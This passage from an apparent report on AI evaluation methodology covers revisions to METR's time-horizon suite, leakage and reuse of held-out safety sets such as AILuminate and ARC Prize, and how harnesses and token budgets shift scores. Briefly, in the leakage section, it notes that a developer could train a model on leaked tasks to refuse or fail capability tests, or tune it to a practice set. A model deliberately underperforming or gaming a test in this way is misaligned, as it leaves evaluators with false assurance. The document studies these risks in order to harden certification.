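METR sets no pass mark, but suppose a regulator treats a time horizon of 180 minutes or more as dangerous. The same GPT-5 model would pass on the old task suite, with a time horizon of 138 minutes, and fail on the new one, with 214 minutes.

Both confidence intervals contain 180, so neither suite's result establishes with confidence which side of the threshold GPT-5 is on. The regulator should have treated the original pass as uncertain even if METR had never changed the tasks. METR says the error has historically been about a factor of two in either direction, though somewhat smaller for comparisons between models, so a model measured at 23% below the threshold could have been above it.

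The regulator could instead pass a model only if its whole interval lies below 180 minutes. GPT-5 then fails on both suites, so its verdict is stable. But o3 passes on the old suite, where its upper limit is 165 minutes, and fails on the new one, where its upper limit is 201 minutes. A stricter rule therefore changes which models get different verdicts on the two suites, but doesn't make every verdict stable.

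The direction of the change also depends on where the threshold is. Around three hours, the new suite generally gives higher horizons and is therefore harder to pass. If the regulator had set the threshold at five minutes, both versions of GPT-4 would have failed on the old suite and passed on the new one. A single revision can make a test stricter for strong systems and more lenient for weak ones, so an assessor has to check its effect near the threshold in use, because an average over all models would hide the difference.

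Changing the tasks can move a horizon this much because a model's success depends heavily on the particular task. METR reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third and has mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, every run had the same result. If each run were an independent draw with the fitted chance of success, this would have been true of only about 60%. Repeating the same tasks therefore adds little information, and the measured horizon depends heavily on which tasks the assessor includes.

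The human times are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how these times enter the calculation, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in the times, as large as the usual difference between people, would move individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error matters little for measuring how fast AI is improving, but it could change a verdict, which depends on a single horizon.

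### Converting scores between versions

An assessor can try to link the two scales, for example by using tasks that appear in both suites. Suppose last year's models took the old suite and this year's took the new one. If last year's models solve 40% of the shared tasks and this year's solve 60%, that gap can't come from a change in the tasks. The assessor uses it to estimate how much better the new models are, and attributes the rest of any difference in scores to the difficulty of the tasks that differ. METR carried over 155 tasks, but it had revised 53 of them, so at most 102 could serve as shared tasks in the strict sense. Each shared task must also stay as difficult as it was, which the acid rain question in the American science tests did not.

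In the other method, the assessor runs the same models on both suites and works out which score on one corresponds to each score on the other. The suites don't need to share any tasks, but the models must still be available.

Item response models can combine the two kinds of overlap. In the simplest version, each system has a capability and each task a difficulty, both on one scale, and the chance of success depends only on the gap between them:

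log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = capability − difficulty.

If a system solves an old task half the time, its capability equals that task's difficulty, which can be set at 0. Suppose it solves a new task 27% of the time. The log-odds are about −1, so the new task has a difficulty of 1. If a newer system solves the new task half the time, its capability is also 1, and we can predict that it would solve the old task 73% of the time without testing it. Ho and colleagues (2025) used this method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* to place many tests on one scale, which underlies Epoch's Capabilities Index. The method requires that shared systems or tasks link all the results, directly or through other results, and that one number be enough to describe each system's capability. A system that is strong at coding and weak at planning could easily break the second condition.

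METR's figures allow a rough trial of linking by shared test-takers. GPT-4 1106's time horizon went from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, and Opus 4.5's went from 289 to 320. A straight line through these two points on logarithmic scales has a slope of log(320/3.6) / log(289/8.5), or about 1.27. For a model with an old horizon of *x* minutes, the line predicts a new one of 320 × (*x*/289)^1.27. GPT-5's old horizon was 138 minutes, so the line predicts about 125, but METR measured 214.

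Two points are a crude basis for a conversion, and noise may explain the miss. Moving Opus 4.5's new horizon across its confidence interval, from 170 to 729 minutes, changes the prediction for GPT-5 from about 76 to about 240 minutes. GPT-4 is also a weak reference point, because its 57% fall happened entirely between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people that long are about equally difficult for AI systems, so a horizon in that range can move a lot when capability has hardly changed.

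These two anchors seem to have been an unlucky choice, since all five of the remaining models in METR's comparison scored about 1.5 to 1.7 times as high as the line predicts. A conversion based on all six models other than GPT-5, which matches the average and spread of the logarithms of their scores on the two suites, gives GPT-5 about 164 minutes. This is much closer to the measured score and well within the measured interval. But with the threshold at 180 minutes, GPT-5 still passes on the converted score and fails on the measured one.

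The right conversion may also depend on who made the model, a problem that better statistics would not solve. The three Claude models rose by 7%, 11% and 18%, while OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 rose by 29% and 55%. If this pattern is real, the two suites fail Dorans and Holland's requirement of population invariance. Five models with wide intervals are not enough to tell whether it is. But an assessor who had derived the conversion from Claude models alone would have expected GPT-5 to reach at most about 163 minutes.

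Conversions get riskier beyond the range of the models used to derive them. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, describes a rule of thumb derived from models that took both tests: about five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, used a similar index internal to Anthropic to estimate that the best available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. METR considers its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so that estimate can't be checked against a direct result. Naam objects that such figures far exceed what models achieve on real work, where they reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his own adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. His comparison is weak evidence about whether the conversion is correct on METR's scale, because METR's tasks are tidier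 than company work and its human times come from people new to the problem. It is still a good reason not to treat a converted score as a measurement of real work.

### Backfill and freezing

Since conversion is so uncertain, it is usually safer to test both systems on the same version, which requires knowing when the version has changed. Inspect Evals, a public library of tests for the Inspect framework, gives each test a version with a number and a letter, such as 3-A, as explained in its *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time*. The maintainers raise the number when they change something that can affect results, such as the scoring, dataset, prompts or time limit. They change the letter when only the way of calling the test is different, for instance because an option has a new name. Results from 3-A and 3-B remain comparable, but results from 3-A and 4-B may not be.

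Under this rule, even a small fix to a grader raises the version number, but the international guidance described earlier would count it only as a patch. The number still doesn't show whether the new version is easier or harder to pass.

The library's example is MLE-Bench, which tests machine-learning engineering. Between versions 3-A and 4-B, the maintainers raised the time limit for each task to six minutes. In the example's illustrative scores, GPT-4o gets 90.9% on the older version and GPT-5 gets 95.5% on the newer one. Some or all of that gain could come from the extra time.

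One remedy is backfill, in which the assessor reruns GPT-4o on version 4. It gets 92.0%, and the gap shrinks from 4.6 points to 3.5. The other is to freeze the test by reinstalling version 3 and running GPT-5 on it. GPT-5 then gets 94.0%, a gap of 3.1 points. Both remedies remove the difference between the tests, but the standard errors in the example are between 4 and 7 points, so neither comparison establishes that GPT-5 is better. Reducing those errors requires a larger sample.

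Freezing the suite keeps verdicts comparable but also keeps the suite's faults. If three of twenty tasks have broken checks, a frozen suite passes the dangerous system 2.5% of the time, while a repaired one would pass it 0.6% of the time. Backfill uses the better test, but it can overturn verdicts that people have already relied on, as it would for GPT-5 with a threshold of 180 minutes. The assessor then has to withdraw the old pass or explain why it stands.

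Backfill is also possible only while the old models are available. METR ran GPT-4 0314 and o1-preview on its new tasks in Vivaria, the old software, before the models were withdrawn. Without those runs, it would have had no new estimate for either model. An assessor who expects to revise a test should therefore run the candidate tasks on current systems while those systems are still available, even if the new version is not ready for use.

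### Longer and more open-ended tasks

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could already do most of it. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its estimates, and in May it added the warning about horizons above 16 hours. On November 20, it changed the tasks again in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

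According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The newest models, such as Opus 5.5, nevertheless reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

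Nguyen and Fithian warn that longer tasks may not extend the existing scale, even though their length is still measured in human time. So far, difficulty for AI systems has risen fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, apart from a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, but tasks of 100 hours may not follow the same trend. If difficulty is flat there too, a model's horizon could rise from 50 hours to 200 with little gain in capability. They recommend plotting each task's estimated difficulty against its human time whenever the suite grows, which would reveal any such stretch.

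Designing a good evaluation requires judgement about what is worth measuring, which is a different ability from completing a well-specified software task. If an assessor combines the two in one score, weakness in one can hide strength in the other. Suppose a system solves 30% of a set of hacking tasks and therefore fails a test with a 20% limit. If the assessor adds an equal number of open-ended tasks and the system solves 5% of them, its overall score drops to 17.5% and it passes, although it is as good at hacking as before. The assessor can avoid this by giving a separate verdict for each set of tasks, which also allows the old verdict on hacking to stand.

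## Can a held-out set be reused, disclosed or replaced?

A test can lose its meaning even if its tasks don't change. An assessor who sends a chatbot 1,000 dangerous requests wants to know how it would respond to other dangerous requests. The score indicates this only if the developer hasn't prepared the system for those 1,000 in particular, so assessors keep a held-out set secret. Publication or contamination can end that secrecy, and so can testing one developer's systems so often that the developer can tune them to the results.

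### How tasks leak

Publishing a held-out set does the most obvious damage, because models can then be trained on it. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on public test sets from HELM Lite, a collection of benchmarks. GPT-2 then scored 96.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 80.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model on the leaderboard.

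Contamination can be accidental. MLCommons (2026), a nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks, points out that many developers have policies against training on test data but still struggle to keep it out of their enormous datasets.

A hidden set can also lose its value without leaking. The ARC Prize Foundation tests AI systems on puzzles in which they must infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) argue in *ARC Prize 2025* that developers can now "overfit" a hidden set, accidentally or on purpose, if it closely resembles the public tasks and the model has trained on enough public material. Their evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour code in its reasoning, with green for 3 and magenta for 6, even though the prompts gave the grids as numbers and never mentioned ARC or colours. This strongly suggests that the model's training data included ARC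 material, but the foundation couldn't say how much that had raised its score.

*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) likewise distinguishes contamination by test items from overtraining on a type of task. An assessor can fix contamination by switching to unseen tasks, but won't detect overtraining that way if the new tasks come from the same source as the old ones.

### How much leakage buys a pass

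Leaks cause false passes mainly in tests of good behaviour, where a model needs a high score to pass. However, a developer could also use leaked capability tasks to train a model to refuse or fail them.

Suppose a system handles a share *p* of fresh requests safely, a share *L* of the test set has leaked, and the system handles every leaked request safely. Its expected score is

*L* + (1 − *L*)*p*.

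If a system handles every leaked request safely, one that is safe on 80% of fresh requests scores 90% once half the set has leaked. It passes a 90% mark but fails 20% of fresh requests, twice the rate the mark allows. In general, a system that is safe on a fraction *p* of fresh requests reaches a pass mark *m* when a fraction *L* = 1 − (1 − *m*)/(1 − *p*) of the set has leaked.

| Safe on fresh requests | Leak needed for a 90% mark | Leak needed for a 99% mark |
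|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 98% |
| 80% | 50% | 95% |
| 85% | 33% | 93% |
| 89% | 9% | 91% |

Small leaks matter only for systems that are already near the pass mark. A leak of close variants raises a score less than a leak of the exact requests. If a system handles 80% of requests safely, and 95% of those whose variants have leaked, it needs variants of two thirds of the set to reach 90%.

### Testing the same developer again

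Repeated testing gradually fits a system to the held-out set, even if the developer never sees a task. The developer submits a version, looks at the score, keeps the changes that raised it and submits again. Some of those changes helped only by luck on these particular tasks, and they accumulate over repeated submissions.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed that reusing a held-out set can make a classifier appear more accurate than it is. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, and built a classifier from the 500 most strongly correlated. Its measured accuracy on the held-out set was more than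 63%.

Their remedy, Thresholdout, is an algorithm that stands between the analyst and the held-out set. For each question, it compares the average on the training data with the average on the held-out data. If the two agree to within a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training figure, and the analyst learns only that they agree. Otherwise it returns the held-out figure with some noise added and deducts one from a budget *B*. It stops answering when the budget runs out. To answer *m* questions to within τ, with a probability of at most β that any answer is further off, a held-out set of this order of size is enough:

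(ln(*m*/β) / τ²) × √(*B* ln(ln(*m*/β)/τ)).

The required size of the held-out set depends on the number of questions only through logarithms, so one set can be used for a great many questions. The required size grows much faster with the number of times the analyst overfits.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simpler mechanism for machine learning competitions. It publishes a new score only if the entry beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With *k* submissions and *n* test examples, its error is at most of the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), and no mechanism can reduce the error below the order of (log *k*/*n*)^(1/2). The error on an ordinary leaderboard can be of the order of √(*k*/*n*), because an entrant can submit sets of random answers, keep those that score above 50% and combine them by majority vote. Going from 10 submissions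 to 1,000 multiplies that error by ten, but raises the Ladder's bound by only about 12% on a set of 12,000 examples.

The guarantee is still loose. For 100 submissions on 12,000 examples, Blum and Hardt's theorem guarantees with 95% confidence only that the published score is within about 14 percentage points of its true value. The corresponding figure for a single test of a system fixed in advance is 1.2 points. These are worst cases, and errors can be much smaller in practice. When Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to a real competition, they found little overfitting even on the ordinary leaderboard.

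A certification can also reveal less than a leaderboard does. Suppose the assessor says only "pass" or "fail", and the developer stops at the first pass. Every earlier result is "fail", so the developer could have planned the whole series of versions in advance, and the results don't help it tailor new versions to the tasks. The chance that at least one dangerous version passes is then at most the number of versions times the chance that a single dangerous version passes. On the earlier test, which allows four successes on twenty separate tasks, a dangerous system passes 0.6% of the time, so the chance of a false pass across ten dangerous versions is at most about 6%. Drawing fresh tasks for each version would give nearly the same figure, because the added risk comes from the extra attempts rather than from reusing the tasks. An assessor can control that risk by limiting the number of attempts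 or making the pass mark stricter.

These results depend on assumptions that often fail for AI developers. Blum and Hardt show entrants the test questions and hide only the correct answers from them. In a test of whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests, everyone knows the correct answer, so a developer that finds the requests in its own server logs can train on them. Both papers' guarantees also require the test examples to be independent draws from the population the claim is about, but nobody has a list of all dangerous requests to draw from.

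The Ladder's basic version also assumes one account per entrant. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of examples it needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts, and a company that submits several product lines separately is much like an entrant with several accounts. A more basic problem is that the Ladder reports the best result so far. This is harmless in a competition but unacceptable in a safety certification, because a new version of a chatbot that was less safe than its predecessor would keep the predecessor's score.

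### METR's public tasks

It is often hard to tell whether a score reflects a leak. Of the 228 tasks in METR's suite, 34 are public along with their solutions. In March 2026 METR recalculated models' 50% time horizons using only the private tasks. Most moved by no more than 5–10%, some up and some down, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. If certification required a horizon below eight hours, the model would fail on the full suite and pass on the private tasks.

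METR doubts that training on the public tasks caused the drop. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on any of them, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench material. The difference came almost entirely from four RE-Bench tasks, on which Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of attempts and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, in at most half. Opus 4.6 also seems good at other optimisation problems of this type. METR therefore suspects that a few tasks simply have a large effect on the horizon.

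METR's explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't confirm it. Every RE-Bench task is public, so removing the public tasks also removes a whole type of work that the model is good at. METR could distinguish between the two explanations by writing a few private tasks of the same type and running Opus 4.6 on them.

### Hidden and practice sets in use

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full version of MLCommons' safety test for chatbots, also called AILuminate. MLCommons randomly split the test's 24,000 prompts, which cover 12 hazard categories, into 12,000 official prompts and 12,000 practice prompts. Developers can request the practice set, and anyone can read a tenth of it. MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret. It also keeps the exact design of the automatic grader secret, because a developer could use the grader to filter a chatbot's answers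 and get a perfect score even if the chatbot weren't perfectly safe.

MLCommons also holds reserve prompts, which it can rotate into the official set to check for overfitting. Its rules discourage developers from tuning a chatbot to selectively refuse the test's topics, and a violation can lead to a permanent ban. Developers who publish results from a superseded version must label them obsolete.

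AILuminate's grades depend mostly on how a chatbot's rate of unsafe answers compares with that of a reference system. A chatbot with twice the reference rate gets "Fair". By the leakage formula, its grade would rise to "Good" if slightly more than a quarter of the official prompts leaked, and to "Very Good" if three quarters did. The top grade, "Excellent", requires unsafe answers to at most 0.1% of prompts, or 12 in 12,000. A chatbot that fails 1% of fresh prompts would reach that grade if 90% of the official prompts leaked.

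The practice set creates a subtler risk because MLCommons designed it to be statistically equivalent to the official set. MLCommons offers an offline practice test that developers can use to repeatedly align a system to the benchmark. This lets them find and fix real weaknesses, but Chollet and colleagues warn against a public set that closely resembles the hidden one. A chatbot tuned on the practice prompts may do well on the official ones because it has learned how three contractors write dangerous requests. Reserve prompts by the same contractors wouldn't expose this, but prompts from a different source might. MLCommons' plan to bring in volunteers and public contributors could help, although its stated reasons are scale and quality.

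ARC Prize has to send its test tasks to the servers of the companies whose models it tests, so it calls that set "semi-private". Its testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*, requires companies not to retain the data, and web search stays off during tests. The foundation also tells developers not to use its evaluations as a development tool, and it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. Such rules can leave a model without verified results. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the foundation declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic would have retained the questions.

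ARC Prize accepts outside submissions only if their public and semi-private scores are within 10 points of each other on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. This would catch a system that had only memorised the public tasks. But the scores could also agree if both sets were equally contaminated, so ARC Prize also tracks the gap over time. A narrowing gap may mean that the semi-private tasks have been exposed.

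### Replacing the set

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, by collecting new test images with the original procedure. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new images but ranked in nearly the same order. If years of repeated testing on the old images had caused the drop, the newest and best models should have lost the most points, but they didn't. The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

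For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, a new set of problems in the style of the public test GSM8K. Some model families did noticeably worse on the new problems, which suggests they had overfitted to the old ones, while the leading models showed little difference.

The more recent *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) made a smaller change, paraphrasing existing questions instead of writing new ones. Accuracy shifted, but the order of the models largely held. But *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites Moritz Hardt's argument that rankings on modern tests covering many tasks are much less stable than in the ImageNet era, and that adding weak models can reorder a leaderboard.

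A stable ranking is little help when a verdict depends on a threshold. *EvalBuilder* (2026), a paper on automatically generated benchmarks, measures ranking and score accuracy separately because a new test can keep systems in the same order while shifting or compressing every score. If every system scores 12 points lower on the new test, one that scored 95% on the old test may still rank first, but it misses a 90% pass mark.

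A replacement set preserves a verdict under these conditions:

- It covers the same hazards and kinds of user, with the same scoring and at least as many tasks.
- Developers have had no access to the new tasks or to close variants.
- Systems that can't have seen either set score the same on both, particularly near the pass mark. If they don't, the assessor has to link the two scales and adjust the mark.

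The last condition is easy to get wrong when the old set has leaked. The system that is safe on 80% of fresh requests and scores 90% on a half-leaked set would score 80% on an equally difficult replacement. An assessor who attributes the drop to harder tasks might lower the pass mark to 80%, and the system would still pass. The pass mark would then be permanently lower because of the leak. The assessor can tell whether the new tasks are harder only by testing systems with no exposure to the old set, such as models trained before anyone wrote it.

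The safer way to get a replacement is to divide one pool of prompts at random at the start and lock part of it away. Any difference in difficulty is then due to chance. When scores are near 90%, two random sets of 12,000 prompts will usually agree to within about 0.8 percentage points, but two sets of 100 can differ by 8.

MLCommons now plans to retire prompts according to how they perform, for instance when they no longer distinguish between systems, and then rebalance the set's coverage and difficulty. Retiring prompts that every chatbot handles safely makes sense if the prompts have leaked. But if chatbots have really become safer on them, removing them lowers the score of an unchanged system, and the score no longer reflects the same mix of requests.

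### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Secret tasks are hard for outsiders to inspect. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified and find its faulty checks because the tasks were public. In a secret set, a similar fault could distort verdicts for years. MLCommons' answer is to keep the prompts private but publish the criteria for choosing and retiring them, with a record of who wrote each prompt and why. Outsiders can then criticize the process, although a well-documented process can still produce bad prompts.

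Publishing a sample partly solves the problem. The public tenth of AILuminate's practice set contains 1,200 prompts. If MLCommons chose them at random and reviewers found that 5% were faulty, the reviewers could infer that about 5% of the secret official set was faulty too, give or take little more than a percentage point. They wouldn't know which official prompts were faulty, so someone with access would still have to find and repair them.

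New technology may make it easier to hide the tasks from the developer during a test. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google pilot with MLCommons, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and others. The pilot runs confidential tests on a Gemini Flash Lite model inside an encrypted environment, where Google can't see the prompts and the evaluators can't see the model's weights. If it works as described, this would remove the main reason for calling a set only "semi-private", though it wouldn't show outsiders whether the prompts are any good.

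Tasks still used for certification should stay secret, because a leak can produce false passes that no reader of the report could detect. Secrecy matters less once the assessor retires a set. Publishing the retired set lets outsiders check the verdicts that relied on it, though it also gives developers more material to train on. Publishing tasks that explain how to make a weapon would still be reckless, so the only realistic way to scrutinize them is to give vetted reviewers access to the secret set.

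## Can the harness, the budget or the prompting change?

A system's score depends heavily on how the assessor runs it, even if the tasks stay the same and remain secret. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% on the hidden games with one harness and 99.9% on the same games with another. If a score of 80% or more counted as dangerous, Astra would pass the safety evaluation with the first harness and fail it with the second.

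### What the model can remember

The two harnesses differ mainly in how much of its own work the model can still see. OpenAI had investigated this in July, after an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly on the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, so Sol lost its early moves too.

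OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in this finding because both settings are features of its API, but ARC Prize then saw a similar effect in its own tests of Astra.

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. Its Provider Adapter harness preserves the hidden reasoning and compacts long conversations. Astra's scores also depended on how much reasoning effort ARC Prize allowed:

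| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

No fixed correction would convert one column into the other, because the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

Many readers nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that Sol scored on the hidden games with the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had published this comparison itself. When both models use the Standard harness, the improvement is 55 points instead of 92.

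Tools can improve performance further. A third harness let Astra run its own code, and Astra wrote maze solvers and programs to predict the movements of patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

### Tokens and retries

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that models try to attack. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models on two of AISI's ranges, a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. It is the source of the gain of up to 59% from a tenfold larger budget mentioned earlier. Each tenfold increase in budget improved performance by roughly the same amount, and AISI saw no plateau.

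AISI's *More compute, more capability* offers the explanation that the number of tokens a model needs grows with the time a task takes a skilled person. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. The corporate range would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An assessor who stopped at 10 million would have recorded that no model could finish the attack, however skilled the models were.

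The token budget can determine whether a model passes a safety evaluation. AISI estimates that the best current models can complete short cyber tasks with 80% reliability up to a time horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. If passing required a time horizon below eight hours, the same models would pass on the smaller budget and fail on the larger one. The 14-hour figure is partly extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. ITPro also reports that AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token limit so that its results stay comparable.

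Applying that limit to every model understates some more than others. AISI found that the trend for models released over the past year is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of a large budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern across seven benchmarks and up to 12 models. An assessor who holds the budget constant may therefore understate each new generation by more than the last.

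More tokens don't always help much. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, from 64,000 tokens to 5 million, scores rose by 11.9 points on average. On HealthBench, a medical test, going from 16,000 to 10 million added only 0.3 points.

An assessor can check whether a budget is large enough by looking at how fast the score is still rising when the tokens run out. McFadyen and colleagues calculate

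*g* = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀ 2,

which is the gain in points per tenfold increase in tokens. They call growth weak if *g* is below 1, or in other words if the last doubling of the budget added less than about 0.3 points. On AISI's short cyber tasks, all ten models were still above that level at 50 million tokens. A flat curve is more reassuring, but only for the harness in use, and McFadyen and colleagues tried just one.

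Letting a model submit again after its first answer also raised scores, by between 6.4 points on the mathematics test FrontierMath and 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 25.2 points when the harness gave the model feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it didn't. These scores count a task as solved if any submission was correct. That is a fair measure of the threat from a hacker, who can see whether an attack worked, but it may overstate the threat from someone who can't check the model's advice.

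The same total budget can give different scores, depending on how the assessor divides it. Replacing one long attempt with ten short ones raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, the average rose by only 2.8 points, and three of the newer models did worse.

### When the harness changes the question

A harness can also change what the model is asked. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether a bare model's safety scores still hold when the model runs inside a harness, or "scaffold". Gringras pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick a convenient analysis afterwards.

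Six models answered questions from four benchmarks, covering social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and whether a model refuses the right requests. Each model answered directly and in three harnesses. ReAct lets the model alternate between reasoning and simple tools. In the multi-agent harness, a second copy of the model criticises the answer and the first may revise it. Map-reduce splits the question into parts, has the model answer each part separately and then combines the answers. Across 60,112 scored answers, the results were:

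| Harness | Safe answers | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.9% | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.2) |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.2) |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) |

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split the question, restoring them only in the final step. Gringras put the options back into every part for 200 questions on bias and truthfulness. This recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models and none of it for the fifth, Llama 4. Across all five, map-reduce had reduced the number of safe answers by 173, and putting the options back recovered 103 of them.

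Much of the drop on those two benchmarks therefore seems to come from the changed question format. The repair also added an instruction to consider the options, so it doesn't fully isolate the effect of the format. The lower score still matters to a company that uses such a harness, because its users get the whole system's answers.

The wording of instructions had large effects too. In a further experiment, Gringras kept the number of steps the same but told the models more and more forcefully to look for bias. Accuracy on the bias benchmark fell for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22 for Mistral Large 2. The models tended to answer "cannot be determined" even when the passage contained the answer.

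Gringras departed from the study's registered plan by adding a sixth model, changing the main statistical model, and adding the sycophancy benchmark after realising that the original questions tested factual knowledge. Opus 4.6 helped build the software that tested it. Without Opus, the map-reduce loss is 5.6 points, so the main finding doesn't depend on that model.

### Showing that a change made no difference

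If an assessor switches harnesses and finds "no significant difference", this means only that the data don't rule out a difference of zero. A small study may not rule out a large difference either. Suppose a model gives 76 safe answers to 100 questions in the old harness and 70 to another 100 in the new one. The difference isn't significant, but its 95% interval runs from a fall of 18 percentage points to a rise of 6.

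An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The assessor chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be acceptable, and then has to show that the true difference is smaller. Gringras registered a margin of 2 points in either direction. One test has to rule out a fall of 2 points or more, and another has to rule out a rise of that size. At the usual 5% level, both tests pass when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −2 and +2.

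For the multi-agent harness, that interval was −1.37 to −0.28. The harness lowered safety by a statistically significant amount, but it passed the equivalence test because the drop was smaller than the margin. At a score of about 76%, with independent answers, an assessor would need more than 2,500 answers per harness to establish equivalence within 2 points, even if the harnesses were identical.

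The margin has to suit the pass mark. A 2-point margin may be negligible for a system that scores 97% on a test with a 90% pass mark. But AILuminate's top grade allows unsafe answers to only 0.1% of prompts, and the same margin would let that rate rise to 2.1%.

Equivalence on average also doesn't establish equivalence for the system being certified. The multi-agent harness lowered GPT-5.2's overall score by 3.9 points and raised Llama 4's by 3.8. On sycophancy, map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, so the average over all models barely changed. An assessor who relies on an equivalence test should therefore run it on the model being certified, separately for each benchmark that affects the verdict.

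### Which harness for which claim

OpenAI's May playbook matches a harness to each of its three kinds of claim. The last column of this table applies the working criterion and does not come from OpenAI.

| Claim | Harness | What may change at the next test |
|---|---|---|
| What a system can do under strong elicitation | The strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have | The harness, prompts and budget, as users' methods improve |
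| One system does better than another | The same budget, and either one shared harness or a fixed set of standard ones chosen beforehand | Nothing, unless the assessor reruns the older system |
| Safeguards withstand a given kind of attacker | The strongest credible attack that such an attacker could mount | The methods of attack, but not the kind of attacker |

If a certificate makes a claim about the most a system can do, keeping the harness fixed gradually weakens it, because users learn to get more out of systems. In the earlier ten-attempt test, a dangerous system with a 50% success rate passes 5.5% of the time. A year later, users might have learned to reach that 50% rate with a system that still succeeds only 30% of the time in the old harness. An assessor who kept the old harness would pass that system 38% of the time, making a false pass seven times as likely even though the tasks,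 scoring and pass mark hadn't changed.

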